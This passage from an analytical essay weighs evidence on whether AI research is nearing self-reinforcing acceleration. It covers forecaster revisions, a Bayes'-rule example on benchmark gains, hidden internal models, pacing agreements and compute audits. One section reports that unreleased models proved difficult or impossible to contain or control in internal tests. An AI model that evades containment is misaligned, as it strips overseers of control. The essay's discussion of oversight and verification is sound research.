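METR's report has since weakened the last of these. Diminishing returns and rising costs are real, but the feedback equation already includes them in β, so they prevent an explosion only if they outweigh the extra effort that better AI supplies. Smith mentions a second sceptical analysis, by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it required more research spending. We would expect this even with *r* above 1, as long as people and purchased chips still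 supply much of the effort. The rising spending is a stronger objection where it pays for experiment compute, because better software can't supply more chips.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents can make up for their individual weaknesses. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of research takes half a million tokens, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. But the calculation assumes that the agents have reached expert level at today's running costs. If they duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments, λ will be low and most of the extra workers will add little.

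Patel (2026) replies in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from poor to superhuman within a few years because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. He had recently expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, and that progress was part of the reason he changed his mind. The comparison fits work that a computer can check, such as speeding up training code, better than it fits choosing which idea to try in a large training run.

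Naam's point about short tasks also bears on Tadepalli's second condition, that AI must keep taking over longer pieces of research. Tadepalli's capability return of 3.45 is based on METR's horizons, which double about every four months. OpenAI's internal horizon at 50% success grew 2.6-fold between March and October, and using that rate instead lowers the return only to about 2.9. But the horizon at 80% success grew just 1.3-fold, which would lower the return to about 0.8, too little for an explosion. The 80% figure is less reliable, but if it is the right measure of which research tasks AI can take over, people would remain the bottleneck even if software efficiency improved fast enough.

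## What forecasters predicted and how they changed their minds

Forecasters combine models like these with recent trends and their own judgment to estimate when AI will automate AI research. Several have published estimates for years, so we can see how much each new generation of AI changed their estimates.

### The authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, sets its takeoff in 2027 because its team thought that was the most likely single year. Their median dates, by which they saw a 50% chance of takeoff, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the team, suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

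The table gives median forecasts from two of the authors for when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They now define it as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Most of the figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and some of the early ones used looser definitions. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

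| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
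| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 partly because of an argument Lifland had helped develop about how much AI would still lack after it mastered the benchmarks. He suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had also influenced him. Pretraining did slow down at OpenAI, but the company's training loss began to fall steeply a year later. Lifland moved his own date later in July 2025, after correcting errors in the team's model and considering evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

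The April 2026 revision reversed part of this. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential with a four-month doubling time, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date of automation forward by about six months. His median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved about 18 months earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

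In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates but felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo was struck that separate estimates based on time horizons, coding speed and company revenue gave nearly the same answer. The three forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

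In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's minds. It implied an acceleration to which their own model had given less than a 4% chance. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected an SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

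They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gave late 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to futures that matched METR's finding, gave February 2027. These dates are fairly close together, but most of the methods depend on data from one company over one year. If Anthropic's figures exaggerate AI's contribution, several of the estimates will be too early.

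The group also compares actual progress with its scenario. Its first assessment put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the assessors replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

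*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the grade had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. The forecasters' largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, and they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario describes. In November they calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That is a large recovery from 17%, but it relies on METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

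### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra's January forecast is easier to score because it concerned a single measurement at a fixed date. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest time horizon METR had measured, at about five hours. On the long-run trend, the longest time horizon would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress might be faster than that trend. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

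Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. METR then had 19 software tasks in its suite that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months in November. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to about 96 hours by the end of December. Even 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, would grow to 42, just above the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. That forecast was therefore very probably too low, and her March guess looks about right. The error came from giving too much weight to the slower long-run trend and too little to the models of 2025.

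Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful much longer. Several people can usually divide a month-long project among themselves, which is hard to do with a one-hour task. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage while others did the separate parts, and together they might complete software projects of any size. She expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

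### Greenblatt's forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt has given three probabilities for nearly the same event, the full automation of AI research by the start of 2029.

| Date of forecast | Probability by the start of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About 25% |
| August 2025 | About 15% |
| April 2026 | About 26% |

He cut the first figure after progress in 2025 fell short of what he had thought plausible. He thought automation by 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. He calculated, in work published by Redwood Research, that the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days to reach that level, and he gave this a 25% chance. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, but that is for tasks AI completes half the time.

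Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains why he returned to a higher figure. Opus 4.5 and its OpenAI rival had exceeded his expectations, and the next models did so again. He had also seen agents complete software projects that would take a person months or years, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. He had expected time horizons on such projects to be about four times those on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long.

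Greenblatt predicted that these horizons would reach years or decades of human work by the end of 2026. GitHub's rebuild of its Copilot software, which would once have taken a whole team a year or two, supports this prediction. He also found that AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks, and that little of the work in AI research is easy to check. For these reasons, he changed his forecast for AI research by only 11 percentage points after a large error in his forecast for software.

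### The 2025 pilot study

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a slightly larger group of eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions. The two organisations asked them whether, in any two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow three times as fast as it had from 2018 to 2024.

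| Condition or event | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The two groups disagreed much less about acceleration once they imagined AI succeeding at month-long research projects. They would have learned little from success on day-long machine-learning tasks, because many already expected it by 2027. But they still disagreed about the consequences. Even if progress became ten times as fast, the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the extreme events.

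There were 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different. METR calls the results only suggestive.

The question is now close to its deadline, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the end of 2026. Anthropic's internal index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, more than three times the roughly 8 points a year that the public index gained before April 2024. This suggests that the 8% forecast was too low, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the comparison covers one company, mixes two scales and counts index points instead of effective compute.

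### How 421 forecasters did on 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a larger survey, in which 421 people answered questions about 2025 set by the AI Digest newsletter around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far from representative of experts.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
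|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at an annual rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
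| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecaster expected fast progress on the benchmarks and was nearly right. Forecasters greatly underestimated revenue, partly because the starting figure was out of date, but growth of almost fivefold in a year would have beaten most forecasts even with an up-to-date figure.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance, so the results couldn't show which group was right. Two forecasters can predict the same scores and still differ by decades on when AI will replace workers, because they disagree about how well a benchmark score predicts whether AI can do a job.

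### Probabilities for takeoff and for a plateau

By late 2026, even people who predicted much later dates gave substantial odds to a takeoff. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the odds from a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the odds from Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) gives the figure from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives his own view in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026).

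| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clark (May) | AI research fully automated by the end of 2028 | Over 60% |
| Kokotajlo (November) | An intelligence explosion before 2029, giving AI better than any human expert | Over 50% |
| Erdil (November) | The same | About 20% |
| Mowshowitz (November) | A SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano (November) | Superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down | About 33% |

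Clark's job gives him access to unreleased models but also a financial interest in AI's success. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he calls his conclusion a "reluctant view" because its implications are so large. His company, Anthropic, made an even bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt explained his doubts in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. AI has since produced mathematics of that quality, but the prediction also covers biology and engineering, and only a few months remain.

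These forecasts don't give a probability for a plateau, and Erdil's 20% for an explosion leaves 80% for everything from a halt to rapid, steady progress. Brendan Halstead's August forecast gives a better idea of the highest probability a plateau could have. He put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering his model's figures because they felt too confident. The remaining 20% includes both a plateau before AI can automate coding and progress that continues too slowly to get there by 2035. His figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they exclude a halt imposed by governments.

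### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Most well-known sceptics expect AI to keep improving but doubt that its progress will speed up further progress or extend to every kind of work. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Lambert (2026) predicts in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that AI will surpass people at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to make models dramatically different in nature. METR's report on Anthropic is compatible with this view, since AI was not yet making major contributions at the company on its own.

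Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours comes closest to forecasting a general slowdown. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he points out that by 2030 the AI industry will be using a huge share of the world's new chips and memory. Laboratories could then no longer gain computing power by taking chips from other uses, so he expects progress to slow unless something new is driving it by then. How much it would slow depends on the extent to which better methods need growing compute.

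Wiblin also thinks AI may lack abilities that present training methods teach poorly, such as original insight and learning from a few examples. Training on tasks with checkable answers may do little to improve performance on messier ones. One of his examples is an AI-managed café in Stockholm, which opened with $18,000 and had $2,000 left after two months. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, but a person would rarely order 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, as the AI did.

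Some of the sceptics' evidence quickly became outdated. In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, and by November it had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He also thought Claude Fable 5 marked a return to Anthropic's old pace after Claude Mythos Preview, though he warned that two data points weren't enough to be sure. METR's later analysis, which included unreleased models, found that the faster pace had continued.

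The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a forecast that nobody can check for another three years, but one of its reasons already looks wrong. It describes progress from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o3-mini as moderate and slow, whereas the time horizons METR measured were doubling every few months. Its claim that models make elementary mistakes has held up better, since even the best models of November 2026 gave inconsistent answers to easy questions.

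Other sceptics identified a real weakness but misjudged its effect. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that large companies got little humanlike work from AI because of the models' limitations, especially their inability to keep learning on the job (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Useful coding agents arrived that winter, although as far as Wiblin could tell, there had been no progress on continual learning. By November 2026, Patel thought AI might be only a couple of months or years from matching the best human AI researchers.

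The strongest recent case for caution came from Tadepalli (2026), who had at first endorsed METR's conclusions. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* argues that the staff reports behind some of the new forecasts can't be right. On his assumptions, if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. He doubts that its researchers would agree.

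The 98% comes from treating individual speed as much more valuable than headcount. In his figures, making people seven times faster is worth about as much as having 50 times as many of them, which is close to seven squared. By the same rule, the 1.7-fold gain per person implied by OpenAI's staff survey is a speed-up of only 1.3 times, the square root of 1.7. The two companies may differ, but the gap between 1.3 and 7 is far too large to ignore in a forecast that depends on the speed-up.

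Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind's return to the leading group. If AI-assisted research had become decisive, a lab with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Google's return is fair evidence against one company pulling permanently ahead, but weaker evidence against acceleration across the industry, because Google could have caught up through its enormous computing power or by learning from its rivals.

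### Do forecasters overreact?

If a forecaster knows that their next revision will probably go in a particular direction, it makes sense to revise at once. The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should therefore be hard to predict. Frequent reversals suggest that the forecaster is overreacting to new evidence, while long runs of revisions in one direction suggest that they are taking it in too slowly.

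Kokotajlo changed his median about ten times between 2018 and November 2026, and only two of those changes reversed direction. We would expect four or five reversals if each change were equally likely to go either way. Lifland also reversed direction twice, in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Over the whole period, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra all look slow to react. Mowshowitz thinks the rush to revise forecasts in November mostly corrected earlier failures to update, though he worries that some people have now gone too far.

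The last two years look more like overreaction. Within 22 months, Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2027 to the end of 2030, and then he went back to expecting superintelligence in 2027. Greenblatt's probability fell by 10 percentage points and then rose by 11. At the start of 2026, Wiblin was explaining why forecasters had grown more cautious, just as coding agents were leading them to change their minds again. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025 and called them powerful alien tools two months later.

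Reversing a forecast can be reasonable, because the evidence can change direction too. Greenblatt told a reader that GPT-5 was not the main reason for his 2025 revision, and that its release only prompted him to write it up. These forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo's dates drew on Lifland's arguments in February 2025 and on a conversation with Greenblatt that August, so the three forecasters' similar revisions are closer to one independent revision than to three.

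The November revision covers two steps. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence for the first, that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for the second, that progress will then keep accelerating. He argues that METR's finding rules out the view that a shortage of compute would prevent any large speed-up, but that compute could still become the bottleneck later. Tadepalli adds that METR studied only AI research, so its report doesn't show whether automated researchers could quickly master fields where data is scarce.

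A SAR in 2027 requires only the first step, and several kinds of evidence from 2026 support earlier dates for that step. TED-AI before 2028 requires both steps within 13 months, so if forecasters overreacted in November, the overreaction is most likely in the 35% to 65% for TED-AI.

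## What the next generation could and could not settle

Forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 will soon be able to check their dates against new models. The next release is evidence only if the hypotheses predict different results for it. The table gives rough predictions for a leading model released six months after the last one.

| Measure | Plateau | Steady progress | One-off jump | Self-reinforcing acceleration |
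|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Hardly falls, even in larger runs | Falls about as much as the added compute and usual gains in method predict | One unusually large fall, then the old pace | Falls further than predicted, release after release |
| ECI | Almost no gain | About 7 points | About 14 points once, then 7 | 14 points or more, with growing gains |
| Time horizon | Hardly longer | About 3 times as long | About 10 times as long once, then 3 | 10 times as long or more, with growing multiples |
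| Judgment tasks | No better | Slightly better | Perhaps better once | Enough better each time to take over decisions from people |
| Labour uplift | Levels off | Rises no faster than research gets harder | Rises once, if at all | Keeps rising faster than research gets harder |

The ECI row uses the industry's pace of 14 points a year, and the time-horizon row uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The jump is hypothetical and adds six extra months of progress at once.

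The first three rows measure how fast models are improving, and the last two help explain why. If a model gained 14 points but its judgment and the labour uplift stayed the same, the most likely cause would be a new method or a large purchase of compute. Thomas Kwa guessed in a July note for METR (2026) that AI would double the overall pace of research and development once labour uplift reached about 3.5. If a careful measurement found uplift well above 3.5 but progress hadn't sped up, a shortage of compute or harder research would probably be cancelling out the gain.

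The judgment row matters most for OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because its staff still supply most of the research ideas.

Whether progress counts as steady also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's internal index has risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, so a 14-point gain in six months would be no faster than the company's recent pace. The same gain in the industry's best score would be twice as fast as that score's trend.

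### A worked example with Bayes' rule

ECI scores are uncertain by a few points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, slightly less than that range implies, and that luck moves each model above or below its trend by a similar amount. The gap between two models then has a standard deviation of 3 points.

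Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after a new result. We multiply the hypothesis's earlier probability (its prior) by how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the answers so that they add up to 100%. With these errors, the likelihood of a gap is proportional to

*e*^(−(gap − prediction)² / 18)

The priors are invented: 10% for a plateau, 50% for steady progress, 20% for a jump at the next release and 20% for a lasting doubling of the pace. The doubling stands in for self-reinforcing acceleration, which would look much the same at first.

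Suppose the next model gains 12 points in six months. Steady progress predicts 7, so its likelihood is *e*^(−25/18), or 0.25. The jump and the faster pace both predict 14, so each has a likelihood of 0.80. The plateau's likelihood is 0.0003. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.125 for steady progress, 0.160 each for the jump and the faster pace, and almost nothing for the plateau. Dividing each result by their total, 0.445, gives the second row of the table.

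| ECI gains, six months apart | Plateau | Steady progress | One-off jump | Lasting faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (priors) | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 12 | Under 0.1% | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 12, 12, 14 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 12, 8, 6 | Under 0.1% | 23% | 77% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 39% | 61% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 2, 11, 8 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

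The rows with three gains account for neighbouring gaps sharing a model. If that model's score is too high, the gap before it looks too large and the gap after it looks too small.

A single strong release makes steady progress less likely, but it doesn't show whether the gain is a one-time jump or the start of a lasting change in the pace of progress, since both predict the same first gain. Claude Fable 5.2 is close to this case. It gained 11.5 points over a model released five months earlier. The argument over Claude Mythos Preview was hard to resolve for the same reason. A single weak release makes a plateau about four times as likely as before, but steady progress remains the better explanation.

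Two more releases help so much because the gap between the predictions grows while the errors stay the same size. The predictions for steady progress and for the doubled pace differ by 7 points after six months and by 21 points after eighteen.

The near-certain results in the table depend on the assumed size of the errors. If the standard deviation of a gap were 5 points instead of 3, one gain of 12 would leave the probability of steady progress at 45%, hardly below its prior. Three gains of 12, 12 and 14 would still put the probability of the faster pace at 94%. However, more releases can't remove an error that affects every new model, such as one caused by new benchmarks that happen to suit the latest training methods.

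The length of time that releases cover matters more than their number. With the original errors, a gain of exactly 14 points after six months favours the doubled pace over the old one by about 15 to 1. If a laboratory reached the same total through three evenly spaced releases over the same six months, the odds would rise only to about 21 to 1. Releasing models every month or two, as laboratories now do, therefore adds less evidence than it appears to.

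Distinguishing a faster but constant pace from one that keeps increasing would take longer still. Suppose progress starts at 28 points a year and each further five points take 5% less time than the last five. Scores would be less than one point ahead of a constant 28 points a year after six months, four points ahead after a year and 11 after eighteen months. By then, a takeoff could have changed AI research a great deal.

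### Stronger models that the public can't see

This assumes that public models show what laboratories can build. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

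Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

Some of this hidden progress is already visible. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the loss curve that Anthropic published in December, describes three unreleased models on the company's charts, from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss, and its overall score was well above Claude Fable 5.2's.

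Holding models back distorts the public trend only if the delay changes. If every model came out exactly four months late, the public line would have the same slope as the internal one. If the delay grows, the public line flattens:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − months of delay added per month)

Suppose a laboratory improves its internal models steadily by 14 points a year. Over half a year, it lengthens its release delay from two months to eight. The public sees no newer research during that time, so the public score doesn't rise. If the laboratory then cuts the delay back to two months over the next half-year, the public score rises by 14 points. Outsiders would see a plateau followed by progress at twice the laboratory's internal rate, although the research never changed speed.

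Applying Bayes' rule to such scores would give wrong answers with high confidence, because it treats every gap as a measure of research progress. Models kept for internal use could speed up AI research while public scores stayed flat, which is the most dangerous case for anyone who uses those scores to decide when safeguards are needed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

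If companies stop releasing their best models, people may rely more on revenue to judge progress, but revenue can also seem to accelerate when the companies' underlying growth rates haven't changed. Todd found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises.

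### Limits that would look like a plateau

Laboratories might also slow their research on purpose. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction can build AI above a specified level of capability.

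Pachocki's proposal in November was more specific. As Kaplan describes it, each laboratory could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Under such a rule, a chart of loss over time would look like a staircase. Loss would fall to the limit, stay there until the laboratory reached the milestone, then fall again. Someone who didn't know about the limit could mistake the flat part for a plateau and the next fall for a breakthrough.

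According to Lorica, Anthropic expects a limit on pretraining to give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and time to find better ways to train models. More reinforcement learning would let index scores keep rising while loss stayed flat, as happened at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 for other reasons. The better training methods would make the eventual fall in loss steeper, because a laboratory could apply them all at once.

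A lasting slowdown of this kind would still count as a plateau, but it would not show that AI methods had stopped working, and progress could resume quickly if the agreement ended. Planners therefore need to know what caused any plateau.

### Disclosures that would separate the explanations

The public scores alone couldn't distinguish the three situations in the table.

| Evidence | Methods stop working | Laboratories slow down on purpose | Progress continues on unreleased models |
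|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Loss against training compute | Larger runs bring little or no fall | Later runs reach the same loss with less compute, or large runs stop | Keeps falling |
| Dated scores of internal models | Flat | Flat or rising slowly | Keep rising |
| Compute for capabilities research | Steady or growing | Shrinks, if the limits cover it | Steady or growing |
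| Share of research done by AI | Probably levels off | Depends on the limits | Probably keeps rising |

A chart of loss against training compute would be especially useful. With the invented constants from earlier, a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.1, a run with ten times the compute should lower a laboratory's loss from 0.76 to about 0.71. If it does, scale alone explains the improvement. If a run of the old size reaches 0.71, better methods have lowered the loss as much as ten times the compute would have. If the tenfold run stays at 0.76, something has gone wrong with scaling, and several such results would be good evidence of a plateau.

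A laboratory that obeyed a limit of 0.76 would reach it with less and less compute as its methods improved. Its points on the chart would move sideways instead of down, so a deliberate limit would not look like a failure of scaling.

Nobody outside the labs can draw this chart yet, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses but not the compute behind each one. Mowshowitz wants every leading lab, including Google, to publish its losses. He thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because the trend within one family of models matters most at first.

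Laboratories could remove the distortion from release delays by publishing each internal model's score with the date when most staff first had access to the model. METR dated Anthropic's models this way. The scores would be more useful if outside testers produced them with the same tests they use on public models, because internal and public models could then be plotted on the same line.

### Checking how companies use their compute

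If laboratories agree to slow down, outsiders will need to check that they have. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a method with four steps:

1. A company logs all its computing work, with details such as who ran it, on which chips and with what data.
2. It converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the work into capabilities research, other research, service to customers and so on.
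3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it says don't improve capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. They acknowledge that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company could use computers outside the audit or label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could hold the error to about 6%. Even if that means six percentage points of total compute, it is small compared with a fall from 66% to 20%.

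Shares of compute could still mislead if the total keeps growing. With total compute fixed, cutting the share for capabilities research from 66% to 20% reduces its compute 3.3-fold. But if a company's total grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently did, that research would regain its original compute in about ten months. The published figures would therefore have to include the total as well as the shares.

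The categories are also hard to define. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that counting everything a company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade, but would leave no room for safety research or for giving outsiders access to models. Their own definition excludes some of that work. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, so a company could appear to slow down less than it had.

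### Measuring AI's part in research

None of these figures would show whether AI caused an acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures that could help: how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic expects these measures to shift if companies coordinate to slow down, so readers would need to interpret a change in them as carefully as a change in scores.

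AI's share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose all research tasks are equally valuable, AI takes over half of them, and people spread their time over the rest. Research output can then double, because 1/(1 − 0.5) is 2. At a share of 90% it can grow tenfold, if compute doesn't hold it back. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, which by the same formula would raise output by only 35%. The actual gain could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or lower, because some tasks it leads may be ones nobody would have bothered with before.

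*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends tracking several measures together. Its 14 measures include the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. It also suggests trials that compare people's work with AI's. If progress sped up while researcher numbers and compute grew no faster than before, and researchers spent more of their time checking AI's work, that would be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop than the scores alone could provide.

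Outsiders would need to be able to verify the figures. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in the autumn, METR kept the right to disclose the redaction and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This lets readers see where the public case is incomplete, but they still cannot judge the redacted material.

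Some of that evidence could be shared confidentially. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up private reporting systems and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. An auditor with the same data could check METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors.
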